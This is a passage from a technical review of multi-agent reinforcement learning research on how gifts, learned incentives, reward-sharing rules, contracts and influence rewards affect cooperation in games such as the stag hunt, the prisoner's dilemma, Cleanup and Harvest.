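|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2 | −6 | 12 | 4 |
| Forage | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Hunt and give | −8 | −16 | 2 | −6 |
| Forage and give | −9 | −9 | 1 | 1 |

To map the basins, they calculated exact gradients from a wide range of starting policies and followed learning to its end. They repeated this for gifts from 1 to 20 and all three levels of risk. In every case, more starting policies led to joint hunting when gifts were available, and larger gifts generally helped more.

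Wang and colleagues attribute this to reduced risk, since a gift compensates a partner that might end up hunting alone. But the table doesn't support this explanation. A gift raises the receiver's payoff by 10 whether it hunts or forages, so it doesn't make hunting more attractive relative to foraging. In the exact-gradient analysis, the effect has to come from the payoff the giver loses by gifting.

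A worked example shows how. Both agents start with the probabilities in the table below. Without the gift actions, the same 6 to 1 odds would mean hunting 85.7 per cent of the time, just too little, and both would learn to forage. With them, each agent gives 30 per cent of the time, which adds 3 to the expected payoff of all its co-player's actions. The average payoff is 0.25. The gradient changes each action's parameter in proportion to its probability times its advantage:

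| Action | Probability | Expected payoff | Advantage | Change in parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 0.60 | 3 | +2.75 | +1.65 |
| Forage | 0.10 | 4 | +3.75 | +0.38 |
| Hunt and give | 0.15 | −7 | −7.25 | −1.09 |
| Forage and give | 0.15 | −6 | −6.25 | −0.94 |

Foraging still earns more reward than hunting. But giving a gift reduces the giver's own reward, which lowers the agent's average so much that hunting and foraging without a gift both earn more than that. The agent reinforces hunting more because it hunts more often, so over time the agents give less and hunt more. Once they hunt more than 87.5 per cent of the time, hunting is also the better reply, and they settle on it. The same effect speeds up foraging when both agents start out foraging more than they hunt, but those pairs would have ended up foraging anyway.

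### Results with deep learning

Wang and colleagues also trained independent deep Q-networks, which had to estimate the payoffs from play. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 runs that ended in joint hunting, with gifts of 10.

| Stag hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| High risk ($r=-10$) | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Medium risk ($r=-6$) | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| Low risk ($r=-2$) | 25.4 | 22.0 |
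| Medium risk, three agents | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Medium risk, four agents | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0 | 19.7 |

When agents could give gifts, pairs ended up hunting together in about a fifth of runs, whatever the risk. Gifts therefore helped most where agents otherwise almost never hunted together. At low risk, gifts made joint hunting slightly less common, and Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the extra actions made exploration harder. Gifts also helped less in larger groups.

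Agents stop giving gifts once they have converged. In a single-round game, an agent gets more by making the same move without giving a gift, whatever the others do. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that zero-sum gifts neither add nor remove any equilibrium in which each agent always plays the same action. In one of their runs, two agents gave often at first, then learned to hunt together and stopped giving. A designer could therefore remove the gift action after training without changing how such agents behave.

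### Why this does not solve the prisoner's dilemma

The proof applies to every single-round game, including the prisoner's dilemma. But mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium there, so it has no basin of attraction for gifts to enlarge. Defecting without giving is the best reply to anything the co-player does. The reward agents lose through accidental gifts might delay their move to defection, but it can't prevent it.

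A gift that depended on the co-player's move could make cooperation benefit both players. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2. If player 1 gave 1.5 in return for player 2's cooperation, both would gain 0.5. But in Wang and colleagues' game, agents choose their gifts and moves at the same time, so a gift can't respond to a move. Even if player 1 could give afterwards, it would have no reason to do so in a single round.

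In a repeated game, agents could have a reason to give, since the recipient could cooperate only as long as the gifts kept coming, but agents don't necessarily learn to do this. In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested gifts of 1 in a prisoner's dilemma of 50 rounds. Their agents were Q-learners that used simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks. Over 15 runs, agents with zero-sum gifts soon stopped giving and defected on each other. Agents with a gift budget of 10 per episode cooperated for brief periods but did poorly overall. The agents saw both players' previous moves but not the gifts, which made it harder for them to learn to return a gift.

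This reverses the ranking from the commons game, where zero-sum gifts did best. The difference makes sense if zero-sum gifts helped there mainly by teaching agents to use the removal beam, which the prisoner's dilemma doesn't have.

In the same experiments, Kölle and colleagues got much more cooperation from a protocol that exchanges rewards by fixed rules. An agent whose situation isn't getting worse sends its co-player a reward. The co-player answers with a reward if its own situation isn't getting worse either, and with a penalty otherwise. The best version produced mutual cooperation more than 87 per cent of the time. But the designer imposes these rules, and the sender loses none of its own reward, so the result doesn't show that self-interested agents would choose to give up some of their own reward to reward others.

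Agents could instead commit to sharing before the game starts. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, had each of $n$ agents keep a fraction $s$ of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i'=sR_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

With two players, this is Peysakhovich and Lerer's weighted average with $s=1-w$, so cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is the better choice whenever $s$ is below two thirds. Willis and colleagues looked for the corresponding threshold in the seven-agent Commons Harvest. They started with agents that had already learned to strip the orchard and gradually lowered $s$. Over five runs, the average collective return was 295 at $s=0.33$ and 540 at $s=0.29$, the highest they measured. At $s=0.29$, each agent received about 12 per cent of every other agent's reward. Agents bound by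 a commitment can't stop giving, as they could with a gift action. But the researchers set the share, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-interested agents would agree to it.

### Gifts that nobody sees

Giving can be hard to learn even when the giver loses nothing. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies a task in which the gift is a shared resource that one agent leaves for another. Two agents move around a small grid that contains one shared key and a separate locked door for each agent. An agent gets a reward for opening its own door. If both doors are open, both agents get a further reward equal to the sum of the individual ones. To earn this further reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it afterward so the other can use it.

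Each agent sees only the squares next to it. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent has already used it and left it there, which is why Malenfant and Richards call this a hidden gift. The first agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so the task isn't a social dilemma. The task is hard because the reward for dropping the key comes much later, and only if the other agent has learned to use it.

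They tested nine algorithms, running each ten times. All nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random.

| Algorithms | Approach | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN | Combine the agents' value estimates into one for the team | Never dropped the key |
| COMA | Compares an agent's action with others it could have taken | Rarely dropped the key, and never opened both doors |
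| MAPPO, IPPO, SAF | Versions of PPO | Opened their own doors but rarely both |
| Actor-critic policy gradient | Updates each agent's policy with a plain policy gradient | Sometimes opened both doors |

Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key didn't help. Telling them their own last action helped only the plain policy-gradient agents, which then opened both doors much more often than random agents. Their networks had a memory, so they could connect the later reward with having dropped the key. Their success still varied widely during training.

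To reduce this variation, Malenfant and Richards added a correction to the policy gradient. As in LOLA, the idea is that an agent's reward depends on a co-player that is also learning. Let $J_c$ be the expected shared reward and $a_T$ the final action of the episode, taken after observing $o_T$. The correction is

$$\frac{\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}J_c}{\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(a_T\mid o_T)]}$$

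A simpler version, self-correction, uses only the agent's own parameters and policy. The derivation moves a gradient from one factor of a product to the other, which isn't valid in general, so support for the correction has to come from the experiments.

In longer training runs of 26,000 episodes, policy-gradient agents reached a fairly high success rate with or without the correction. The correction made their success steadier, and self-correction made it steadiest. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of the self-correction term, the agents competed for the key and opened both doors less often. This suggests the term affects whether agents leave the key for each other as well as how stable their learning is.

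Two versions of LOLA reached about the same typical success rate as self-correction but were less stable. Unlike LOLA, self-correction doesn't use the other agent's policy, but it requires the designer to know in advance which part of the reward is individual and which is shared.

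## Can an agent learn whom to reward, and for what?

Paying a player to cooperate can work when an unconditional gift does not. If player 1 pays $g$ for each cooperative act in the memoryless prisoner's dilemma, the slope of player 2's payoff with respect to its probability of cooperating, $q$, rises from −1 to $g-1$. Player 2 therefore learns to cooperate if $g$ exceeds 1, and any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both players better off than mutual defection.

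The difficulty is that player 1 gives up reward now and benefits later. Suppose player 1 always defects and transfers 1.5 of its reward to player 2 for each cooperative act. Player 2 starts at $q=0.5$ and after each episode changes $q$ by 0.1 times its slope. The table compares player 1's average reward per round with what it would get if it made no transfers.

| Episode | If player 1 pays | If it doesn't pay | Running total of the difference |
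|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.75 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| 4 | −1.68 | −1.60 | −1.65 |
| 5 | −1.65 | −1.80 | −1.50 |
| 9 | −1.55 | −2.00 | +0.15 |
| 11 | −1.50 | −2.00 | +1.13 |

Rewarding player 2 leaves player 1 worse off in each of the first four episodes, and player 1 doesn't make up the loss until the ninth. By the eleventh, both players average −1.5 instead of −2. But an ordinary reinforcement learner judges its actions by the return from a single episode, and player 2 doesn't change its policy until the episode is over. Within every episode, giving the reward only lowers player 1's return, so player 1 learns to stop. Yang and colleagues designed their method to address this problem of delayed credit.

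### Learning through the recipient's update

Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a policy and an incentive function. The policy chooses the agent's moves and learns in the usual way from all the reward the agent receives, including payments from others. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' chosen actions, and outputs a payment to each of those agents, between zero and a fixed maximum. Because the agents disclose their actions before anyone pays, a payment can depend on the recipient's move, which was impossible in Wang and colleagues' gifting game.

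Let player 1 be the giver, with incentive parameters $\omega$, and player 2 the recipient. They play an episode in which player 2's reward at each step is

$$r^2_t=r^{2,\text{env}}_t+g_\omega(o^1_t,a^2_t)$$

where $r^{2,\text{env}}_t$ comes from the environment and $g_\omega$ is player 1's payment, given its observation $o^1_t$ and player 2's action $a^2_t$. Player 2 then makes an ordinary policy-gradient update with learning rate $\eta$:

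$$\hat\theta^2=\theta^2+\eta\sum_t G^2_t(\omega)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(a^2_t\mid o^2_t)$$

Its return $G^2_t$ includes the payments, so its new parameters depend on $\omega$. Next, both agents play a fresh episode with their updated policies, which reveals what the payments achieved. Finally, player 1 adjusts $\omega$ to increase

$$J(\omega)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^{1,\text{env}}_t\Big]-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t g_\omega(o^1_t,a^2_t)$$

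The expectation is player 1's expected return from the environment under the updated policies $\hat\pi$. The other term is a penalty for the rewards given in the original episode, with a weight $\alpha$ that the designer chooses.

By the chain rule, the gradient of player 1's return is

$$(\nabla_\omega\hat\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta^2}V^1$$

The factor $\nabla_\omega\hat\theta^2$ measures how changing the payments would have changed player 2's update, and $\nabla_{\hat\theta^2}V^1$ measures how much player 1 benefits from a change in player 2's policy. With several recipients, player 1 computes the product of these two factors for each recipient and adds up the results.

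In the memoryless prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 1 pays player 2 $g_C$ for cooperation and $g_D$ for defection. Player 2's learning step changes $q$, its probability of cooperating, by $\eta(g_C-g_D-1)$, and player 1's return rises by 2 for each unit of $q$. The gradient of player 1's return after this step is therefore $2\eta$ for $g_C$ and $-2\eta$ for $g_D$. Player 1 learns to pay more for cooperation and less for defection without being told which move is which. Yang and colleagues used these updates to prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation, but their proof leaves out the cost of paying.

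Like LIO, LOLA differentiates through a co-player's update, but it can influence that update only through its own moves, so its correction vanishes in the memoryless game. LIO's reward adds $gq$ to player 2's return, which makes the corresponding mixed derivative 1, so LIO can change what player 2 learns even without memory. With LIO, player 1 can also defect while rewarding player 2 for cooperating, whereas a LOLA agent has to reciprocate.

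The two methods also differ in timing. LOLA predicts the co-player's update before it happens, while LIO measures the update's effect afterward. When Yang and colleagues tried a version of LIO that used the same episode both to update the co-player and to measure the effect of that update, the giver earned less reward and gave away more than it needed to.

### What LIO agents learned to pay for

In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best total of −2 per round over 20 runs. A LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating, which is the lopsided result mentioned earlier.

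The Escape Room is a harder test of whom to reward, because any agent can end up at the door or at the lever. Yang and colleagues ran each method 20 times with two and three players. The best possible total is 9 with two players and 8 with three.

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| LIO | Close to the best total in both versions |
| LIO that infers the recipients' policies | Solved both versions, more slowly |
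| Ordinary policy gradient | Negative total |
| Policy gradient with a gift action | Sometimes succeeded, but varied widely between runs |
| LOLA with a gift action | Sometimes succeeded, but varied widely between runs |

The agents at the lever received rewards for pulling it and almost none for other actions. The agent at the door eventually received almost no reward, because rewarding it would not have benefited the others.

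In another version of the game, one agent could only use the door and the other only the lever. A LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner quickly reached a total reward near 9, while LOLA with a gift action found the cooperative solution in two of 20 runs. Yang and colleagues also tried a giver that kept its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes and only then learned from the average result. Like M-FOS, this giver treats a stretch of the recipient's learning as one long episode. It improved the total reward, but much more slowly than LIO.

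Across five runs of Cleanup, two LIO agents divided the labour. One cleaned the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more apples than ordinary learners or inequity-averse agents, and came close to a single controller trained on the total reward. The ordinary learners also started cleaning, but then competed with each other for the apples.

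Yang and colleagues periodically paired the harvester with scripted agents to test which actions it rewarded. For much of training, it gave considerably larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After about 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. By then its real partner rarely missed, so the harvester had little experience from which to keep learning the difference. A learned incentive function can therefore deteriorate because it has succeeded in changing another agent's behavior. In the Escape Room, where agents kept exploring more, the rewards stayed accurate.

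The version of LIO that infers policies uses opponent modelling and simulates the recipient's next update. It still requires the recipient's observations and rewards, and assumes that the recipient learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that this information is available wherever it makes sense to offer incentives. That seems too strong, because an agent that rewards another for cleaning a river has to see that the river was cleaned, but doesn't have to know what other rewards the cleaner receives.

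### Who pays, and who can refuse?

LIO's good results depend on a small penalty for giving rewards. Yang and colleagues set the penalty's weight $\alpha$ to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup. In the Escape Room they set it to 1, but gave the penalty a learning rate a tenth of the one for the benefits.

The worked example shows why LIO needs this help. With the cost included, the gradient for $g_C$ is $2\eta-\alpha q$, which is $0.2-0.5\alpha$ at $\eta=0.1$ and $q=0.5$. At full cost ($\alpha=1$) the gradient is negative, so the payments shrink to zero, even though the benefits of a steady payment of 1.5 would have covered its total cost by the ninth episode. This happens because LIO counts the benefit from only one of the recipient's updates, although the recipient keeps what it has learned.

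A small $\alpha$ compensates for this short horizon but weakens the check on whether a payment is worthwhile. In the runs with $\alpha=0$, the maximum payment was 3, and nothing kept $g_C$ below 2, the point beyond which a giver that really paid would be worse off than under mutual defection. Yang and colleagues found the weight hard to set, because a high cost eliminates payments before either side has learned what they can do. Their experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn what to reward, but much weaker evidence that it would do so if the full payment were deducted from its own reward.

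Recipients can lose too. In the version of the Escape Room with fixed roles, the agent at the lever averaged a reward below zero, when it would have got zero by staying put. At first, the LIO agent had to give it more than 1 to make pulling the lever worthwhile. Once the recipient was in the habit of pulling the lever and had almost stopped exploring, the LIO agent could give less than 1 without the recipient going back to its old behaviour.

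Yang and colleagues assume that recipients cannot reject a payment. An ordinary learner would rarely have a reason to reject one, because more reward is always better at the moment of payment. A recipient that looked further ahead might refuse a payment to get a better offer later, like a player resisting extortion.

Letting agents refuse rewards doesn't prevent bribery. Suppose player 2 can take an action that lowers its own return by 0.5, raises player 1's by 1 and lowers player 3's by 2. If player 1 transfers 0.75 of its own reward to player 2 for taking the action, players 1 and 2 each gain 0.25, but the group's total falls by 1.5. LIO would learn to make this transfer as readily as it learns to reward cleaning, because it adjusts incentives to increase the giver's own return. Player 2 has no reason to refuse, and player 3 can't block the transfer. Yang and colleagues leave open how to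 stop agents from misusing incentives to exploit others.

### Giving according to a rule

A designer can avoid the delayed-credit problem by setting a fixed rule for giving rewards, so that no agent has to discover that giving benefits the giver. In 2020, for example, Hostallero and colleagues reshaped agents' rewards using evaluations by their peers.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, based their rule on how much a co-player has helped. Their agents, called LASE, give away a share of their own reward, so the giver bears the full cost. With two players, player 1's share for player 2 is

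$$w=\frac{Q^1(o,a^1,a^2)-\sum_b\hat\pi^2(b)\,Q^1(o,a^1,b)}{\max_b Q^1(o,a^1,b)-\min_b Q^1(o,a^1,b)}$$

The numerator compares player 1's expected return, given the action player 2 took, with the average over all the actions player 2 could have taken. Player 1 weights that average by $\hat\pi^2$, its prediction of player 2's behaviour. One network uses player 1's observation to estimate what player 2 sees, and another uses that estimate to predict how player 2 will act. The denominator keeps the share at or below 1. If the result is negative, player 1 gives nothing.

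Kong and colleagues call this empathy, but the rule rewards help only to the extent that it exceeds expectations. In the prisoner's dilemma, if player 1 expects player 2 to cooperate with probability $q$, it gives player 2 a share of $1-q$ for cooperating and nothing for defecting, so player 2 gets nothing for cooperating when player 1 is certain that it will.

This limits how much cooperation the rule can sustain. Kong and colleagues used payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2 for $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$. If both players cooperate with probability $q$ and predict each other correctly, the learning equations they derive give each player a slope of $1-1.2q$. Cooperation therefore stops rising at $q=5/6$, or 83 per cent, because the gifts are by then too small to outweigh the temptation to defect. Their trained agents, which also remembered the previous round, reached about 93 per cent.

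LASE agents also did well in four grid games, with five runs each. They came close to the highest possible total reward in a stag hunt and in a game about clearing snowdrifts. In the Coin Game and a four-player Cleanup, they did better than LIO and inequity-averse agents but not as well as agents trained on the group's total reward. LIO did poorly in all four games, partly because the scale of the rewards its agents give each other has to suit the game.

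In one Cleanup run, a single LASE agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the environment, but received most of the gifts. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, the LASE group scored 0.80 for equality, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the total reward.

Kong and colleagues also placed one LASE agent among three ordinary learners, and one of the learners began to clean. When they replaced the LASE agent with one trained on the group's reward, it did all the cleaning and got no apples. In a separate test with scripted partners, a LASE agent gave more reward to a partner that always cleaned than to one that only tried to collect apples. These tests suggest that LASE can encourage others to cooperate without being exploited by them.

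A LASE agent shares only the reward it receives at that moment, so a harvester between apples has nothing to give a cleaner, however useful the cleaning is. If the agent's reward is negative, as in the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used elsewhere in this discussion, it passes on part of a loss. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff can therefore turn the rewards it gives into penalties, even though the dilemma is unchanged.

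### Payments that scale with the game

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, set out to make cooperation survive such changes. Their method is called Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE). Each agent $i$ estimates how much better its current step has turned out than it expected. If the estimate isn't negative, it sends its reward $r_i$ to its neighbours as a request. Each neighbour $j$ replies with the difference between its own average reward in the current training epoch, $\bar r_j$, and that request:

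$$\Delta_{ij}=\bar r_j-r_i$$

The agent then learns from an adjusted reward:

$$r_i^{\text{DRIVE}}=r_i+\min_j\Delta_{ij}-\min_j\Delta_{ji}$$

The term $\min_j\Delta_{ij}$ is the lowest reply the agent received, and $\min_j\Delta_{ji}$ is the lowest reply it sent. Either term is zero if there was no request. Taking the minimum means that the worst-off neighbour determines the penalty.

Suppose player 1 keeps defecting while player 2 keeps cooperating, with rewards of 0 and −3. Player 1 sends a request of 0, and player 2, whose average is −3, replies with −3. Player 1's adjusted reward is then −3 and player 2's is 0. Under mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the replies cancel out. The game becomes:

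| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Defect | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now earns 2 more than defecting, whatever the co-player does. Altmann and colleagues prove that the same swap makes cooperation dominant in every prisoner's dilemma.

The proof assumes that the victim's average has already fallen to the sucker's payoff. If the players have been cooperating, player 2's average is about −1, and a single defection gives player 1 an adjusted reward of about −1, almost exactly what it would get by cooperating. Repeated defection lowers player 2's average and brings a real penalty. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that agents respond to systematic exploitation and not to one bad outcome, but it makes the incentive against an occasional defection very weak.

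Differences have the advantage of scaling with the game's payoffs. If a designer multiplies every payoff by 10, the replies also become 10 times as large, and if the designer adds a constant to every payoff, it cancels out. A LIO agent with a maximum reward of 3 can't adjust in this way. After the payoffs increase tenfold, the recipient gives up 10 by cooperating, which is more than the giver can offer. MATE, a protocol that exchanges tokens of a fixed value, has the same weakness, because its token must be worth at least 1 in the original game and at least 10 in the enlarged one.

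Altmann and colleagues compared these methods over 20 runs in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and a twelve-player Harvest. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed best in both versions of the Coin Game and in Harvest, where MATE did slightly better. They then made the rewards grow steadily, decay, jump in steps or oscillate during training. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation, except for brief dips when the oscillation shrank the rewards almost to zero, so that cooperation and defection were rewarded almost equally. LIO maintained its level only in the four-player Coin Game, and MATE only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards. In some other cases, MATE did worse than naive learners.

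The comparison with inequity aversion is weaker evidence about the effect of changing rewards. Altmann and colleagues gave the inequity-averse agents a guilt weight of 0.05, far below the one third needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so these agents were bound to defect even with the original payoffs. Their penalties are also calculated from reward differences, so a large enough weight would still have been large enough after rescaling.

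DRIVE requires honest reports, but a defector does better by staying silent. If it never sends a request, it keeps its 0 and its victim keeps −3, which restores the original temptation to defect. Under Altmann and colleagues' own payoffs, a silent defector gets more than it would by cooperating, although they argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the agent loses the benefits of the exchange. They acknowledge that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests. False replies can also cancel a deserved penalty or impose an undeserved one.

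DRIVE's reward adjustments sum to zero between two players, but may not in larger groups. If one defector exploits two neighbours and each replies with −3, the defector loses 3 only once, while each neighbour gains 3. This is harmless when the adjustments are a training signal within one laboratory, but independent owners settling them as real payments would need a source for the extra 3.

### Putting the payment in a contract

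A contract addresses both funding and consent. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a set of payments that depend on what everyone does. The payments must sum to zero, so no new reward enters the game. The contract changes the agents' rewards for the whole episode if all of them accept it; otherwise, they play the original game.

In their prisoner's dilemma example, a defector must pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel:

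| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defect | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better than defecting by 0.5 whatever the other player does, and any fine above 1 would also make it better. Both players should accept the contract, because they would then both cooperate and get −1 each, with no fine to pay, rather than the −2 each they would get by refusing.

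The veto also protects third parties, but only if the contract needs their consent. In the bribery example, player 3 could reject a contract that rewarded the harmful action, but players 1 and 2 would gladly sign the same deal without player 3.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with one proposer, full information and a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy from any point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats. The proof works because the proposer can keep everything above what the others would get without a contract, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible.

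The proposer's incentive to raise the total also produces an extremely unfair split. Contracts can include a payment for signing, so player 1 could demand 1 from player 2 in return for the contract above. Both would cooperate, and player 1 would end with 0 and player 2 with −2. Player 2 would be no better or worse off than if it refused, while player 1 would do even better than the steady extortioner described earlier, which got at most about −0.5. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers to make outcomes fairer, though this might lower the total. Letting several agents make proposals isn't a simple solution, because an agent may then use its proposal to improve its position in case a later contract fails, and the guarantee of the best total no longer holds.

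Agents also have to learn which contracts are worth signing. Christoffersen and colleagues first trained agents under randomly chosen contracts to teach them how to play under each. They then froze this behaviour and trained the agents to propose and accept contracts. By the time an agent chose a contract, the others had already learned how to respond to it, which removes much of the delay that makes giving hard to learn.

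They tested this procedure with two, four and eight agents, with five runs in each setting. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reached the best total reward with every group size. In Cleanup and Harvest, it generally did at least as well as a single controller trained on the total reward, and much better than selfish learners with or without gifts. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for selfish learners to do best. In a public goods game, the single controller did better.

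One of their games shows why payment can be necessary. An ambulance loses 100 for every step it takes to pass a merge in the road, while the cars in front lose only 1 per step. The total reward is highest when the cars hold back, but they are worse off doing so unless the ambulance compensates them. With contracts, the agents reached about the same total as the single controller.

However, the designers had already decided what the agents could pay for. A contract set a payment for each piece of waste removed in Cleanup, and a fine in Harvest for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby. The agents learned only how much to pay and whether to accept. LIO agents learned which behaviour to reward, but the cost of giving rewards was heavily discounted. Agents in the contract experiments also couldn't break an agreement, because it changed their rewards directly. Agents with different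 owners would need someone to verify what each had done and to collect the payments.

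## Does rewarding influence over others produce cooperation?

An influence reward gives an agent a bonus whenever its action changes what a co-player is likely to do next, whatever the change is. Nobody has to work out which behaviour to reward, as they would with a learned incentive or a contract. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) expected agents with this bonus to coordinate better, and tested them in Cleanup and Harvest. Unlike inequity aversion, the method doesn't require agents to see each other's rewards.

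### How an agent measures its influence

The bonus depends on how a co-player's action probabilities would have differed if the agent had acted otherwise. Suppose player 1 takes action $a^1$ in state $s$, and player 2 then chooses its own action with probabilities $p(a^2\mid a^1,s)$. Player 1 works out how player 2 would have responded to each action $\tilde a$ that player 1 might have taken, and averages the responses according to how likely it was to take each one:

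$$\bar p(a^2\mid s)=\sum_{\tilde a}\pi^1(\tilde a\mid s)\,p(a^2\mid\tilde a,s)$$

This is how player 2 would appear to behave to an observer who couldn't see player 1's action. The influence reward $c$ measures how far player 2's actual probabilities differ from this average, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

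It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. An agent with several co-players adds up its influence on each and learns from the reward $\alpha e+\beta c$, where $e$ is the reward from the environment, $c$ is the summed influence, and the designer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Suppose player 1 chooses A or B with equal probability, and player 2 then goes or waits. If player 2 goes with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, it goes with probability 0.5 on average. The influence reward after A is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. The table compares this with other cases.

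| Player 2 goes after A / after B | Player 1's probability of A | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 | 0 | never taken | 0 |

Player 1 gets no influence reward if player 2 ignores it or if player 1 always takes the same action. It gets a larger reward for an unusual action than for a common one.

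The average reward in the last column equals the mutual information between the two players' actions, which measures how much one player's action reveals about the other's:

$$I(A^1;A^2\mid s)=\sum_{a^1}\pi^1(a^1\mid s)\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid a^1,s)\,\Vert\,\bar p(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

An agent that maximises its influence reward tends to make its co-player's actions depend on its own. Jaques and colleagues reward each action separately so the agent can more easily learn which ones have an effect. They describe this reward as a social form of empowerment, an older intrinsic reward for agents whose actions strongly affect the future state of their environment.

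Unlike opponent shaping, this reward concerns only the co-player's next action. It doesn't measure what the co-player learns.

### Three versions in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. The agents used recurrent networks and saw images of the area around them. Each result comes from five training runs with the best settings they found.

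In the basic version, an influencer calculates its bonus from its co-players' actual policy networks, so a central process has to train the agents together. Influencers also choose their actions first and can influence only agents that don't receive the bonus. The best results came with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

In the second version, every agent also sends a symbol at each step, and the others see it at the next step. The influence reward trains only the policy that chooses these symbols. A separate policy chooses the agent's moves and learns from the game's ordinary rewards.

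The third version does not need central training. Each agent trains a network to predict what the others will do next from its own view and their previous actions. The agent then uses this network to estimate how they would have responded if it had acted differently. All five agents can now influence one another. An agent receives the bonus only for influencing co-players it can see, because its predictions about them are more accurate.

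Each version had a control without the influence reward. In the first control, agents could see one another's actions. In the second, they had the message channel but trained it on ordinary reward alone. In the third, they learned to predict one another. These controls matter because extra information or an extra prediction task could help agents learn by itself. Jaques and colleagues found that seeing others' actions and learning to predict them did help, but groups with the influence reward did better still. The table gives the final collective returns.

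| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A3C learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse agents (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than ordinary learners in both games. They beat inequity aversion in three of the six comparisons, but no version beat it in both games. The version with the learned model, which is the most realistic of the three, did best in Cleanup, but in Harvest it did only about 21 per cent better than ordinary learners.

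The influence agents also had more settings to tune, including the weight of the bonus and how gradually to introduce it. To check that their results didn't depend on one lucky combination, Jaques and colleagues plotted the five best combinations for each method, and the influence agents still did better. In the best setting for basic influence in Cleanup, however, the influenced agents also received a bonus for being influenced, so they had another reason to respond.

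Collective return can also be misleading in Harvest. If one agent never learns to collect apples, the others have one fewer rival and the total rises. Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs. They also multiplied collective return by a measure of equality between the agents, and the influence agents still did best.

### What did the influencers do?

The simplest demonstration used an environment in which one agent was trapped in a box. The other could let it out or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps. Opening the box greatly changed what the trapped agent could do, and the influence reward rose sharply at that moment.

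In this environment, the most influential action was also the helpful one. A more revealing test would let an agent shut a free co-player in a box, which would also change the co-player's behaviour a great deal, although the agent would then lose the chance to influence it later.

The behaviour in Cleanup was less obvious. Jaques and colleagues examined a high-scoring group in which a single agent had the influence reward. Its co-players kept moving while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when going after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that a neighbour couldn't see, its movement signalled that the apple was there, and the neighbour's action probabilities changed. At another moment, it didn't head for the orchard, which signalled to an agent that had been cleaning the river that no apples had appeared yet.

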